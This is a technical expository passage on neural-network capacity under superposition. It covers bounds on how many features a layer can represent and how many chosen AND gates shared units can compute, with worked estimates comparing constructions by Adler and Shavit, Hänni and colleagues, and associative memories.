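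Compressed sensing studies such methods. A classical result is that order s log(m/s) units are enough for ℓ₁ minimization to recover every input with at most s active features exactly. Garg and colleagues contrast this result with their own bound for linear readouts. The extra factor of s in their bound therefore comes from requiring both a fixed linear readout and success on every input. Dropping either requirement makes the dependence on s roughly linear again.

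Two different inputs with s active features each cannot produce the same activation vector if every combination of up to 2s codes has nearly the length it would have if the codes were perpendicular. The condition covers combinations of up to 2s codes because the difference between two such inputs involves at most 2s features. Pairwise separation of the codes is again not enough. Random codes meet the condition with high probability if they are wide enough.

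The table compares the readouts, using 10,000 units and a million features as an example. Its last row uses a leading-order formula that Li and colleagues quote for noiseless random codes and typical nonnegative inputs. Some rows give no number of active features because the theorem does not specify the constant.

| Readout | Inputs | Width needed | Active features in the worked case |
|---|---|---|---|
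| One linear map | Every input | At most order s² log m, at least order (s²/log s) log(m/s) | 6 guaranteed |
| One linear map | Typical inputs | Order s log m | 65, with a 1% chance of failure |
| ℓ₁ minimization | Every input | Order s log(m/s) | – |
| ℓ₁ minimization | Typical inputs | About 2s ln(m/s) | About 690 |

A unit in the next layer cannot run ℓ₁ minimization. It only applies a nonlinearity to one weighted sum, so it is subject to the limits for a linear map with a threshold. Later parts of a network may still be able to recover features packed more densely than those limits allow. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out this kind of iterative decoding.

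### Sets of units in a top-k layer

In the random codes above, every feature affects every unit. A top-k layer leaves only k units on, so each feature's code must use only a few units. Suppose each code is a random set of *a* units, and a unit is on if at least one active feature uses it. The readout reports a feature as present if all *a* of its units are on. The estimates below are direct calculations for these random codes and do not come from a published theorem.

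Codes seldom overlap if they are small, so s active features turn on about s × a units. The layer can therefore hold about k/a features before it has to drop any of their units. Each unit in an absent feature's code is on with probability about k/n, and the feature looks present if all *a* of them are on, which has a probability of about

(k/n)^a.

With n = 10,000, k = 100 and a = 10, the layer holds ten active features. An absent feature looks present with probability (1/100)¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. The expected number of false features on an input is m times this probability, so it reaches one when m is about 10²⁰. Keeping the chance of any false feature near 1% would lower the limit to about 10¹⁸.

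Each unit then belongs to about 10¹⁷ codes, compared with about 530 stored patterns in the associative memory of the same size. The number of codes per unit falls very quickly as more features become active, because the 100 active units have to be divided among those features.

| Active features (s) | Units per code (a) | Limit on m | Unit reuse at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 10⁴⁰ | 2 × 10³⁷ |
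| 10 | 10 | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁷ |
| 20 | 5 | 10¹⁰ | 5 million |
| 25 | 4 | 10⁸ | 40,000 |
| 50 | 2 | 10⁴ | 2 |

With 50 active features, the random code can hold no more features than a layer with one unit per feature. Setting m(k/n)^(k/s) equal to one gives k = s · ln m / ln(n/k). The number of active units must therefore grow in proportion to s log m, much like the width needed to read typical inputs with a linear map. In a top-k layer, the number of active units limits capacity long before the number of possible codes does.

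These limits also apply only to typical inputs. An absent feature with ten units looks present whenever ten active features each use a different one of those units. If each unit belongs to 10¹⁷ codes, many such combinations exist, but a randomly chosen input is very unlikely to contain one.

With an eleventh active feature, about 110 units would be candidates for the 100 places. If the layer dropped the excess at random, a given feature would keep all ten of its units only about 40% of the time. A readout that accepted eight units out of ten would still detect it about 95% of the time. This would also make false features more likely, and the limit on m would fall from 10²⁰ to about 2 × 10¹⁴. That is still far more than any layer would need, so a designer can make the readout tolerant of missing units.

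### What finite precision adds

If activations had unlimited precision, the number of units would not by itself limit how many features a layer could hold. The digits of a single real number could list the labels of all the active features. Shi and colleagues therefore count the states that a layer can actually distinguish. If each activation lies between −R and R, and two values must differ by at least Δ to be distinguishable, then n units have at most (1 + 2R/Δ)^n distinguishable states. Telling N inputs apart requires

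log₂ N ≤ n · log₂(1 + 2R/Δ).

The same argument gives a ceiling for the top-k layer. There are about 10²⁴² ways to choose which 100 of its 10,000 units are on, or 803 bits. With ten active features there are about m¹⁰/10! possible inputs, so they cannot all have separate states if m exceeds about 7 × 10²⁴. This ceiling applies to any choice of codes, while the random codes reach 10²⁰. If each active unit could take two different nonzero values, the layer would gain 100 bits and the ceiling on m would rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000.

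Having enough states does not make the features easy to read. Li and colleagues describe a nonlinear code that represents s active features with 2s numbers. It uses the coefficients of a polynomial whose roots are the features' labels. With ten active features out of a million, some coefficients can be as large as 10¹²⁰, and the readout has to detect differences that are tiny compared with the coefficients. Vompa raises a similar objection to storing a list of the active features' labels. The list is compact, but a small error in one label can turn it into the label of an unrelated feature.

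Codes spread over many units need more width but tolerate noise much better. In the layer with 10,000 units and random ±0.01 entries, suppose each activation receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.04, four times one feature's effect on any single unit. The readout adds up 10,000 small contributions, so the noise in its result has a standard deviation of 0.04, well below a threshold of 1/2. Vompa proves that the tolerable noise falls only as 1/√(log m) as the number of features m grows.

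None of these counts include the units and weights that the next layer needs to read the features. Garg and colleagues point out that a layer contains only as many linear readouts as it has units. If the next layer had 10,000 units, it could read at most 10,000 of the 10²⁰ possible features directly, and its weights would have to specify which ones.

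## Why a chosen set of computed features is limited by the weights

In the chosen AND task, the units and the nonlinearity stay the same for every list of m' pairs, so only the weights can determine which ANDs the network computes. Adler and Shavit derive a lower bound on the weights by counting the possible lists.

### Counting the possible lists

Four features form six pairs. If a network has two outputs that each compute the AND of a different pair, there are 6 × 5 = 30 ways to assign pairs to outputs. A network with four one-bit weights has only 16 settings, so at least two assignments would have to share a setting. The network would then behave identically for both and be wrong about at least one. Five one-bit weights have 32 settings, which is enough to give each assignment its own, but this doesn't prove that a five-weight network can do the task.

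In general, m features form P = m(m − 1)/2 pairs. Weights that hold B bits in total have 2^B settings, and there must be at least as many settings as ordered lists of m' different pairs, so

B ≥ log₂[P(P − 1)…(P − m' + 1)].

If the list contains only a small fraction of all pairs, the right-hand side is close to m' log₂ P. The network then needs about log₂ P bits of weights for each AND, which is the number of bits it takes to pick one pair out of P. Because P is at least m', the product is at least m'!. The logarithm of m'! is of order m' log m', so the network needs at least order m' log m' bits of weights.

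This bound applies to a network that can be set to compute any list. A network built for one list may need far fewer bits, for instance if the list pairs feature 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on. Such lists are rare, since fewer than one in 1,000 can have a description more than ten bits shorter than log₂ of the number of lists.

### From bits to units

If a network has L layers of n² weights each, and each weight holds b bits, its weights hold Lbn² bits. With L and b constant, n² must be at least of order m' log m', so the number of units must be at least of order

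√(m' log m').

Solving for m' gives a limit of order n²/log m'. Near that limit m' is almost as large as n², so log m' is roughly 2 log n, and the network can compute at most order n²/log n chosen ANDs.

Deriving the bound on units from the bound on bits requires the matrices to be square, so that the input and output features both share n units. Suppose each of the m input features and m' outputs had its own unit, and only the n units between them were shared. The network would then have n(m + m') weights, and the counting argument would only require n to be of order log m'. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that an earlier construction by Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni, which gives inputs and outputs their own units, needs fewer units than their bound allows. The bound on bits still holds for that construction, because its larger matrices contain enough bits.

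The precision of the weights also matters. In related work on networks that memorize arbitrary input-output pairs, storing Q pairs takes roughly Q bits, but about √Q weights are enough under some assumptions. Each weight must then carry about √Q bits. A limit based on the number of weights or units must therefore also assume a limit on the bits per weight.

### Why the activation function does not matter

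The proof can be pictured as a way of sending messages. A sender and a receiver both know the architecture and have agreed on a numbering of all possible lists. To send a number, the sender transmits weights that make the network compute the corresponding list. The receiver runs the network on every allowed input, works out which list it computes, and looks up the number. If the weights always took fewer bits than the number, this scheme would compress every message, which is impossible.

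This argument holds however the network computes its output, because Adler and Shavit allow any function of the weights and the input, even one that no computer could evaluate. Replacing ReLU with a top-k rule, or adding feedback between units, therefore cannot reduce the number of bits required. Unlike the theorems for ReLU layers, this lower bound applies directly to a top-k layer, for any k.

The bound on bits also doesn't depend on superposition, because a network with a separate unit for every feature needs just as many bits to be able to compute any list. Sparser inputs don't lower the bound either, because the proof only uses inputs with two active features, the fewest that can make an AND true.

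### Networks that make mistakes

Real networks make errors, so one setting of the weights could serve for two lists that rarely differ. If the errors are random, with the correct output more likely than not, the receiver can run the network several times on each input and take the most common answer. Systematic errors, where the network is always wrong on certain inputs, need a different proof.

Adler and Shavit start with a simpler task, the permutation problem. The network has m input features and m output features, and a chosen permutation specifies which output each input should activate. There are m! permutations, so a network without errors needs at least log₂(m!) bits.

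Now let the network be wrong on up to a fraction δ of the m inputs that activate a single feature. Two permutations that differ on only a few of these inputs might share a setting of the weights, so the proof considers only a family of permutations in which any two differ on more than 2δm inputs. With 100 inputs and δ = 10%, any two members differ on at least 21. The network's outputs differ from the intended permutation on at most 10 inputs, and therefore from any other member on at least 11. The receiver can then identify the intended permutation as the closest one, as in an error-correcting code.

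The family also has to be large. We can build it by picking any permutation, discarding all those that differ from it on at most 2δm inputs, and picking again from what remains. Each pick discards at most m!/((1 − 2δ)m)! permutations, because that is the number of ways to choose 2δm inputs and rearrange their outputs. The family therefore has at least ((1 − 2δ)m)! members, and the network needs at least

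log₂[((1 − 2δ)m)!] bits.

For m = 100,000 features, the bound is 1.52 million bits without errors, 1.19 million with errors on 10% of inputs and 0.26 million with errors on 40%. For any fixed error rate δ below 1/2, the bound remains of order m log m.

The result also applies to ANDs if we fix a set of m' pairs of features and vary only the order of the outputs. For each pair, the proof uses the input in which only those two features are active. This input makes exactly one of the m' ANDs true, so the task becomes a permutation problem with m' inputs, and the bound is of order m' log m'.

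The proof measures errors only on the listed pairs, because a network can score well over all two-feature inputs without any information about the list. With 100,000 features and 3 million listed pairs, a network that always outputs zero is correct on 99.94% of inputs with two active features, because so few pairs are on the list. Shi and colleagues caution against reading the proof's error rate as a rate over all two-feature inputs.

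### When the order of the outputs is free

So far, a list has specified which output computes which AND. If the order is irrelevant, m'! ordered lists become one, and the network needs at least

m' log₂(P/m')

bits. This is still of order m' log m if m' is smaller than P by some power of m. If the list contains a constant fraction of all pairs, it falls to order m'. With errors on fewer than 1/8 of the test inputs, Adler and Shavit prove a bound of order m' for lists of up to half of all pairs. Their proof takes 2m' candidate pairs and considers lists of m' pairs that differ from one another on at least a quarter of the candidates.

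The task without order is much easier than it might seem, because it requires only the correct collection of output values. Since every value is 0 or 1, the network only has to determine how many of the listed ANDs are true. For an input with two active features, it only has to recognize whether the pair is on the list. Recognition was also less demanding than recall in the associative memory.

With 100,000 features and 3 million listed pairs, an exact count gives about 12 bits per AND if the order of the outputs doesn't matter and 32 if it does. The extra 20 bits specify which output belongs to which pair. A later layer usually needs this information to distinguish "in French and mentions a dog" from the other ANDs. We could allow any order and match the later layer's readouts to it, but the readout weights would then have to carry the 20 bits.

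If the list contains every pair, as in the universal AND, the bound without order is zero.

### What the bound implies for trained networks

Adler and Shavit interpret their result as a limit on compressing networks, for example by removing weights or training a smaller network to imitate a larger one. Such methods cannot reduce the weights below the bound without losing some of the functions the network could have computed. But people who compress a trained network usually want to preserve only the function it learned. Shi and colleagues point out that the bound does not constrain a single specialized function, and that applying it to compression would require showing that the model's task meets the bound's assumptions.

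Adler and Shavit also sketch a possible extension to language models. They consider different shuffles of a training text of r words. If any two sufficiently different shuffles led to clearly different trained models, the architecture would need on the order of r log r bits of weights. They do not prove this premise, and it cannot hold for texts of every length. The number of shuffles grows with r, but the architecture's weights have a fixed number of possible settings, so for a long enough text even very different shuffles must sometimes produce the same weights.

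The estimate of r log r bits is also too high for long texts, because swapping two copies of the same word leaves the text unchanged. With a vocabulary of V words, there are only V^r texts of length r, so the argument can give at most r log₂ V bits.

### Is there an exponential gap?

Adler and Shavit conclude that there is an "exponential gap" between representing features and computing them. Representing m' features can take as few as order log m' units, while computing m' chosen ANDs takes at least order √(m' log m'). They cite nearly perpendicular directions and Bloom filters as ways to represent features. A Bloom filter stores an item by turning on a set of bits, much like the random sets of units in a top-k layer. In the earlier example, with 100 of 10,000 units on, such sets could represent about 10²⁰ possible features with ten active at a time. A layer of that size with one-bit weights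 can compute at most a few million chosen ANDs.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different resources. The codes in activity storage can come from coin flips made in advance, so nobody has to choose them or record them in the layer's weights, and the figure of 10²⁰ doesn't include any weights. If an earlier layer had to assign a chosen code to each feature, its 10⁸ one-bit weights could not supply even one bit per feature. The figure for ANDs applies when someone chooses the list of ANDs and the weights have to record it.

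Weight storage is a fairer comparison, because what it stores is also chosen and recorded in weights. Recalling a stored partner is the permutation problem with one active feature. The input codes are the cues, the output codes are the partners, and the permutation specifies which partner belongs to which cue. The same proof shows that a memory that can be set to recall any pairing of M known cues with M known partners needs at least log₂(M!) bits.

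For the 410,000 pairs in the 10,000-unit Willshaw memory, this comes to about 7 million bits, or 17 per pair. But the memory stores about 57 million bits, because the partners are arbitrary patterns rather than items from a known list.

The equivalence holds only while one feature is active. The constructions in Adler and Shavit can also handle two active features, but the half-filled Willshaw memory cannot. Two 13-unit cues presented together activate 26 input units. If the weights are independent, a wrong output unit has about a 58% chance of reaching the threshold of 13, so about 5,800 wrong units become active.

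Some computations also avoid a counting limit. Li and colleagues find that the AND of every pair of features can be read from a random code of width on the order of s log m, the same order as for reading the features themselves. The number of readable ANDs can therefore grow exponentially with n/s, although n does not include the separate readout unit that each AND needs. The exponential gap is between content fixed in advance and content that the weights must specify, rather than between representation and computation.

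### Bits per AND and bits per pattern

We can use the counting argument to compare chosen ANDs with stored patterns on the same weights. This comparison is a direct calculation and does not come from a published theorem. It uses a layer with 10,000 input units, 10,000 output units and 10⁸ one-bit weights.

With m = 100,000 input features, there are about 5 billion pairs, so specifying one AND takes log₂(5 × 10⁹) ≈ 32.2 bits. The weights can therefore specify at most 10⁸/32.2 ≈ 3.1 million ANDs, or 310 per unit. Specifying an arbitrary 13-unit pattern takes 140.2 bits, so the same weights can specify at most about 713,000 patterns. The table adds the other cases and converts each limit into unit reuse, assuming every output code has 13 units.

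| What the weights specify | Bits per item | Most items | Unit reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANDs without order | 10.5 | 9.5 million | 12,400 |
| Partners from a known list | 20.8 | 4.8 million | 6,300 |
| ANDs in a given order | 32.2 | 3.1 million | 4,000 |
| Arbitrary 13-unit partners | 140.2 | 713,000 | 930 |
| ANDs with arbitrary 13-unit codes | 154.5 | 650,000 | 840 |

By this count, the weights can specify more than four times as many ordered ANDs as arbitrary patterns. An AND takes less information to specify because its output code is known in advance and the weights only have to record which pair of features activates it. If the weights also had to produce an arbitrary 13-unit code for each AND, the limit would fall to about 650,000, slightly below the limit for patterns. The information needed to specify an item depends on how many alternatives it was chosen from, and computing an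 AND does not inherently require more information than recalling a pattern.

The advantage of ANDs with known codes grows slowly with layer size. A pattern of about log n units takes order (log n)² bits, while an AND takes order log n bits as long as m is at most a fixed power of n. The limits are therefore of order n²/(log n)² for patterns and n²/log n for ANDs. If the codes also have about log n units, the limits on unit reuse are of order n/log n for patterns and n for ANDs. With 16-bit weights, the limits for ordered ANDs and arbitrary patterns would both be 16 times higher, so their ratio would stay the same.

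These ceilings assume that the network makes no errors. If it may be wrong on 10% of the listed pairs, Adler and Shavit's proof shows only that it can compute at most about 6 million ANDs. This limit is much higher than 3.1 million partly because the proof counts only the possible orders of one fixed set of pairs, not the possible choices of that set.

The counting argument also does not prove that any network can reach the limit. The Willshaw memory reaches 57% of the limit for patterns when half of its weights are on, but most recalls then contain an error. At 250,000 patterns, where nearly all recalls are exact, it reaches 35%. For ANDs, the network also has to keep interference between shared units low enough to read each result, and the counting argument ignores this interference.

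## How shared units compute many AND gates and keep errors down

A single ReLU unit can compute the AND of two features, each 0 or 1, by adding them and subtracting 1. The result is 1 if both are present and 0 or less otherwise, and the ReLU turns negative results into 0. Computing m' ANDs this way takes m' units. Adler and Shavit use about √m' units, apart from a logarithmic factor, because each AND uses a small random set of units that also help compute many other ANDs.

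### One AND from input to output

Each input feature has a random code of about log m units, and at most two features are active at once. The network then works as follows:

1. It reads each feature by averaging the units in its code. Adler and Shavit call this decompression. An active feature reads at least 1, and an absent one usually reads 0.
2. Each AND has its own random set of about log m' units, its output channel. The network adds the readings of the AND's two input features to every unit in that channel.
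3. It subtracts 1 from every unit and applies the ReLU.
4. It averages the units in each channel to get one value per AND.
5. It compresses the results by adding each AND's value to the units of a new random code for that AND.
6. It sets every unit to exactly 0 or 1.

Steps 1 and 2 are both linear, as are steps 4 and 5, so a designer can multiply the weights within each pair together in advance. No layer then has to hold the separate readings from step 1, which wouldn't fit because there are more features than units. The finished network has only n × n weight matrices, and its ReLUs only ever act on n units.

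A small example has four features, A to D, and 14 units for the channels.

| AND | Output channel |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| A and C | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| B and D | 8, 9, 10, 11 |
| C and D | 4, 12, 13, 14 |

The units in the channel for "A and B" then behave like the single ReLU unit.

| Active features | Sum in units 1 to 4 | After subtracting 1 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1 | 0 |
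| Only A or only B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 2 | 1 | 1 |

When A and B are both active, unit 8 also turns on, although it is not in their channel. It gets 1 from A and 1 from B because it belongs to the channels for "A and C" and "B and D". The average for "A and B" is 1, as it should be. "A and C" and "B and D" each get 1/4 from unit 8, and "C and D" gets 1/4 from unit 4, which it shares with the channel for "A and B". The other five pairs of features give similar results, with an average of 1 for an AND that is true and 1/4 for one that is false.

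(Four ANDs on 14 units save nothing, of course. The savings only come with much longer lists.)

A reading of 1/4 is harmless by itself, but step 5 adds readings. A unit that belongs to the new codes of all three false ANDs, but not to the code of "A and B", would receive 3/4. Step 6 applies a threshold with two more ReLU layers, which turn any value up to 1/4 into exactly 0 and any value of 3/4 or more into exactly 1. So the stray readings that reach any one unit must add up to no more than 1/4.

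Interference between the input codes also causes small errors in step 1. Adler and Shavit argue that the ReLU in step 3 removes these errors if they are small, which is true of units that get no input from an active feature. But a unit with one active input and an error of 0.1 has a sum of 1.1, and subtracting 1 leaves 0.1. Applying the thresholding here as well would remove this error.

### How many ANDs fit

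We can estimate the noise by following one true AND through steps 4 and 5. Suppose that all codes and channels have *a* units. The true AND turns on *a* units, and each of them belongs to the channels of about m'a/n ANDs. About m'a²/n false ANDs therefore get a stray reading of 1/a. A given unit belongs to the new code of any one AND with probability a/n, so it collects about m'a³/n² of these readings, which add up to

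m'a²/n².

With *a* close to log m', this stays below a fixed level if n is of order √m' · log m'. Adler and Shavit prove that this width is enough for any list of m' ANDs. (Their abstract gives √(m' log m'), which would match the lower bound from the counting argument, but their theorems prove only √m' · log m'.) So n units can compute on the order of n²/(log n)² chosen ANDs, a factor of log n below the counting limit.

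The Willshaw memory stores a number of patterns of the same order, (n/log n)². The orders match because the second half of the AND network is in effect an associative memory, with the channels as cues and the new codes as partners. Steps 4 and 5 set the weight between two units to the number of ANDs whose channel contains the first unit and whose new code contains the second, divided by *a*. Apart from the division, Amari's version of the memory uses the same kind of count. The noise m'a²/n² is also the same quantity as Mk²/n², which determined how full the Willshaw weights were. Most counts in the AND network are 0 or 1, so a constant number of bits per weight is enough on average.

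The two capacities have the same order, but their constants are very different. The estimates below are direct calculations, not published results, for the easiest case, in which every feature belongs to only one AND. With 10,000 units and 13-unit codes, four stray readings of 1/13 are enough to push a unit over 1/4. Keeping all 10,000 units below that level on 99% of the inputs that make an AND true limits the list to about 2,400 ANDs. That is less than one per unit, so a layer with a separate unit for each AND would do better.

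With a million units and 20-unit codes, the same calculation gives about 17 million ANDs, or 17 per unit, and each unit belongs to the codes of about 340 of them. A Willshaw memory of that width reaches a reuse of about 35,000 at half filling. The memory can be much fuller because a wrong unit causes an error only if it is connected to every cue unit, whereas in the AND network, connections to about a quarter of the channel units can cause one. The cutoffs at 1/4 and 3/4 are convenient for the proof, and a designer could probably fit more ANDs by moving them closer to 1.

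### Features that belong to many ANDs

A feature's influence is the number of outputs it can affect. For a list of ANDs, this is the number of ANDs that contain the feature. Output channels work well only for features with low influence. Adler and Shavit call a feature light if it belongs to at most m'^(1/4) ANDs and heavy if it belongs to more.

For a list of 100 million ANDs, the dividing line is 100 ANDs per feature. Ignoring constants, the layer has √m' · ln m' ≈ 184,000 units and each channel has about 18. A feature in 100 ANDs sends its value to 100 channels, or about 1% of the layer. Two such features share about 18 units by chance, as many as their own AND's channel contains. Widening the layer by a constant factor is enough to handle that much noise. A feature in 1,000 ANDs would send its value to almost 10% of the layer. Two of these would share well over 1,000 units by chance,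 and these would come on along with the 18 intended ones.

Heavy features therefore use input channels, an idea from the earlier construction by Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni. Each feature gets one random set of units for all its ANDs, so it can take part in any number of them without needing more units. In the example, the set contains 1% of the layer, or about 1,840 units. Any two sets have about 18 units in common by chance, and the network reads the AND of the two features from those units. Input channels thus use the accidental overlap that spoils output channels.

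The drawback of input channels is background noise. Each unit gets input from 1% of the features in the group, and each absent feature contributes a stray reading that averages about 0.0002. There can be at most 2 million heavy features, because the list has 200 million places for features (two per AND) and each heavy feature fills more than 100. With 2 million features in the group, the stray readings at each unit add up to about 4, against a signal of 1, whereas 100 million features would bring the total to 200. A layer about seven times wider would reduce the total of 4 to below 1/4.

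ANDs of a light feature with a heavy one combine the two methods. The heavy feature gets an input channel, and its light partners get random units within that channel. This works as long as no heavy feature has too many light partners, because they all have to fit into the same units. Adler and Shavit treat a feature as "super heavy" if it appears in more than √m' ANDs, or 10,000 in the example. They connect it to a fixed fraction of the whole group of units and each light feature to a much smaller random set.

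Two super-heavy features active together would then turn on a fixed fraction of the group and make many ANDs look true. The network prevents this with one extra unit, which adds up all the super-heavy features and subtracts 1. It comes on only if two of them are active, and then switches off every output that combines a heavy feature with a light one. This is safe because only two features can be active at once, so if both are super heavy, no AND with a light feature can be true. A different part of the network, which uses input channels for both features, computes the AND of the two super-heavy features.

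Each of these methods has its own units, so the groups don't interfere, and the total width has the same order as before. A random draw of codes and channels can still fail. The designer can test the network on every pair of active features and redraw if any pair fails, so the final network contains no randomness and is correct on all allowed inputs. Adler and Shavit also report that output channels emerge in small networks trained in the usual way.

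### More than two active features

Most of this construction works for any fixed number of active features, but the extra unit for super-heavy features does not. If two super-heavy features and a light one are active, the unit turns on and switches off an AND involving the light feature, even though that AND may be true.

Adler and Shavit solve this by running many copies of the network. They repeatedly split the features at random into two halves and give each half its own copy, which computes only the ANDs of features within that half. Each copy switches off if more than two of its features are active. A split isolates a pair of active features if both land in one half and all the other active features land in the other. With s active features, this happens with probability 1/2^(s−1). The network uses enough splits to isolate every such pair at least once, whichever features are active,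 and then combines the results.

The table shows roughly how many splits 100,000 features require. The counts come from a direct calculation of how many splits bring the expected number of missed cases below one.

| Active features | Chance that a split isolates a given pair | Splits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/4 | 118 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 330 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 850 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 53,000 |

In general, the width grows by a factor of order s · 2^s · log m. At a fixed width, the number of ANDs falls by about the square of this factor, because m' grows roughly as n². Storing features takes much less width, because the width a linear readout needs grows as s for typical inputs and about s² for all inputs. If s is larger than a small multiple of log m', the AND network needs more units than there are ANDs, so sharing units no longer reduces the number needed.

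The width of this construction grows exponentially with s, but nobody has shown that the task requires this. The counting argument uses only inputs with two active features, so it doesn't show how the required width changes for larger s. Hänni and colleagues have a construction whose width grows only as s², although it grows faster with the number of features than this one does.

Some limit on s is probably unavoidable. Adler and Shavit credit Ryan Williams with observing that, without such a limit, a single layer with far fewer than m'/log m' units could compute m' ANDs only if the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture were false. This conjecture from complexity theory concerns how fast a computer can find two perpendicular vectors in a large set.

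The network can use the same method for ANDs of three or more features by computing ANDs of pairs, then ANDs of those results, and so on. An AND of eight features takes three rounds, although up to eight features must then be active at once.

### Passing results to another layer

When each layer's output is the next layer's input, small errors can build up. Adler and Shavit avoid this by setting every unit to exactly 0 or 1 after each round of ANDs. The next round then starts from an error-free input, so the network can have any number of layers.

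Hänni and colleagues require a linear readout of each feature to be within some error ε of 0 or 1. This is stricter than requiring a threshold that separates present from absent, and they show why the stricter condition matters. Suppose a layer receives two numbers between −1 and 1, and the two features are whether each number is positive. A threshold at 0 reads both features perfectly. But no single ReLU layer, however wide, can make their AND readable with a threshold, because the numbers can be arbitrarily close to 0 and the layer's output changes only gradually. A later layer can compute reliably with features only if there is a clear gap between the readings for present and absent.

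Readings within ε leave such a gap, but the errors remain in the activations. The next layer combines these errors, and they can grow exponentially over many layers. Hänni and colleagues therefore put an error-correction layer after every layer of ANDs. It returns the same features with smaller errors and computes no new ones.

The error-correction layer gives each feature a new random code of about √(n/s) units, with a random sign for each unit. Each unit adds up the signed readings of all features whose new code contains it. Without errors, the sum would be a whole number, and 0 for most units. The layer rounds the sum to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2, using a staircase function made of ReLUs. If the errors in the sum total less than 1/3, rounding removes them completely.

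Rounding can also fail if three or more active features share a unit and push its sum beyond 2, where the staircase ends. This is rare when few features are active. The new codes overlap too, so the new readings still have errors of order √(s/n), up to logarithmic factors. But if the rounding worked, the size of these errors doesn't depend on the size of the incoming errors.

With this layer, a network of width n can compute a circuit with about n^1.5 features at each stage, again up to logarithmic factors. Each stage takes two layers, one for the ANDs and one for the correction. The theorem covers circuits of depth at most polynomial in m. It holds for all but a negligible fraction of the inputs on which at most s features are active at every stage.

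### Where the exponent 1.5 comes from

The exponent depends on how many errors each unit adds up. If s is fixed, each new code has about √n units, so each unit belongs to about m/√n codes. If every reading is off by ε and the signs are random, the errors in a unit add up to about

ε · √(m/√n).

Rounding therefore works only if ε is below order n^(1/4)/√m. With a million features in 10,000 units, each unit belongs to about 10,000 codes. Errors of 0.01 then add up to about 1, three times what rounding can correct. With 20,000 features, the same errors add up to about 0.14, and about 98% of the units round correctly.

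A better readout could not make ε arbitrarily small. Borobia and colleagues derive a version of the Welch bound that holds for any linear readout. Their proof uses the same m × m matrix of readout responses as that of Garg and colleagues, scaled so that each feature reads exactly 1 when it is the only one active. The diagonal entries then add up to m, and the rank is at most n. The squares of the entries in such a matrix must add up to at least m²/n. The diagonal accounts for m of this, so the average squared interference between two different features is at least

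(m − n) / (n(m − 1)),

which is about 1/n when features far outnumber units. Some readings must therefore be off by about 1/√n, or 0.01 with 10,000 units, even if only one feature is active.

Substituting 1/√n for ε in the rounding condition gives √m below order n^(3/4), or m below order n^1.5. Better codes would not raise this limit, because the average squared interference of random codes is already close to the minimum. Borobia and colleagues generated random codes of seven shapes, and their interference by this measure was within 0.05% of the minimum.

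Adler and Shavit's codes are subject to the same minimum error, but their network can compute n²/(log n)² features because the error is concentrated in a few readings. With 10,000 units and 13-unit codes, one active feature causes a reading of 1/13 for about 1.7% of the absent features and exactly 0 for nearly all the others. The average squared error is 0.017/169, or about 0.0001, which is 1/n. The total error is therefore close to the minimum, but a unit that belongs to hundreds of codes gets exactly 0 from most of them.

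Thresholding keeps most readings at exactly 0. If every unit kept a small error, every reading would be slightly off, and a unit would add up errors from all the codes it belongs to. The error-correction theorem has to allow for this because it covers any input whose readings are all within ε. Short codes are a poor choice here, since the largest error of a 13-unit code is at least 1/13. Lengthening the codes reduces the largest error until it reaches its minimum of about 1/√n, at about √n units. Lengthening them further only increases the number of codes per unit. The best length is therefore about √n, which again gives n^1.5 features.

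The difference between the two exponents matters only in very wide layers. With 10,000 units, n^1.5 is 1 million and n²/(ln n)² is 1.2 million, ignoring constants and the logarithmic factors that Hänni and colleagues leave out. With a million units, they are 1 billion and 5.2 billion.

The difference also largely disappears when we compare unit reuse instead of the number of features. With n^1.5 features and codes of √n units, each unit belongs to about n codes. With n²/(log n)² features and codes of log n units, each unit belongs to about n/log n codes. Apart from logarithmic factors, the reuse is the same, because the network that handles fewer features uses more units for each of them.

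## Reading every pairwise AND from one stored vector

The universal AND covers every pair of input features, so the layer doesn't have to encode a list of chosen pairs. Hänni and colleagues ask how narrow a layer can be if a linear readout must recover the AND of each pair to within an error ε. With 100,000 features, there are about 5 billion pairs, so a layer with one unit per AND would need about 5 billion units. If each unit contributes to many ANDs, about 18,000 units are enough when two features are active at a time.

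### Units that read random subsets

This construction gives every feature an input channel, so each unit reads a random subset of the features. The unit subtracts 1 from the number of those features that are active and applies the ReLU, so it outputs 0 unless at least two are active. The readout for "A and B" averages all the units that read both.

Suppose each of 100,000 features has its own input, and each of 10,000 units takes input from any given feature with probability 6%. Each feature then reaches about 600 units, and two features share about 36 units. The table shows the average reading for "A and B" when different pairs of features are active.

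| Active features | Units that come on, out of the 36 | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 36 | 1 |
| A and C | about 2, which also read C | 0.06 |
| C and D | usually none | 0.004 |

By a direct estimate, a random pair of active features has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of putting at least one of the 5 billion readings on the wrong side of 1/2. With 18,000 units, all the readings would probably be correct for every possible pair of active features.

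Errors grow as more features become active. With five active features and 10,000 units, an AND that contains one of them reads 0.24 on average, and more than a thousand of these ANDs would read above 1/2. Smaller subsets would reduce the error, but two features would then share fewer units, so the layer would have to be wider.

Hänni and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of active features, the width only has to grow as a power of log m, divided by ε², where m is the total number of features and ε is the error. This describes growth in very large networks and is a poor guide to the width of any particular one. Their proof uses a width of order (log m)⁸/ε², which is about a billion units for 100,000 features and an error of 1/2, if we ignore constants.

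The same method works for ANDs of r features if each unit subtracts r − 1 and reads a larger subset. Any boolean function of a few features is a weighted sum of ANDs. For example, "A or B but not both" equals A + B − 2(A and B). One layer can therefore make every such function readable, although the width it needs grows quickly with the number of features involved.

### When the input features share units

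So far, each feature has had its own input. If the features have overlapping codes instead, each unit has to read its subset from the activation vector, and interference adds a small error to every reading. Hänni and colleagues state that a width of order √m/ε² is enough, up to logarithmic factors, but their abstract gives m^(2/3) for the same task. For a million features, the two widths are 1,000 and 10,000 units, ignoring constants, logarithms and the 1/ε² factor.

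In their theorems, the exponent 2/3 appears only for deep circuits with error correction, where it restates the limit of n^1.5 features for n units. But the estimate behind that limit also applies to the single layer, because each unit adds up about m/√n readings, each off by about 1/√n. So m^(2/3) looks like the safer figure for this construction.

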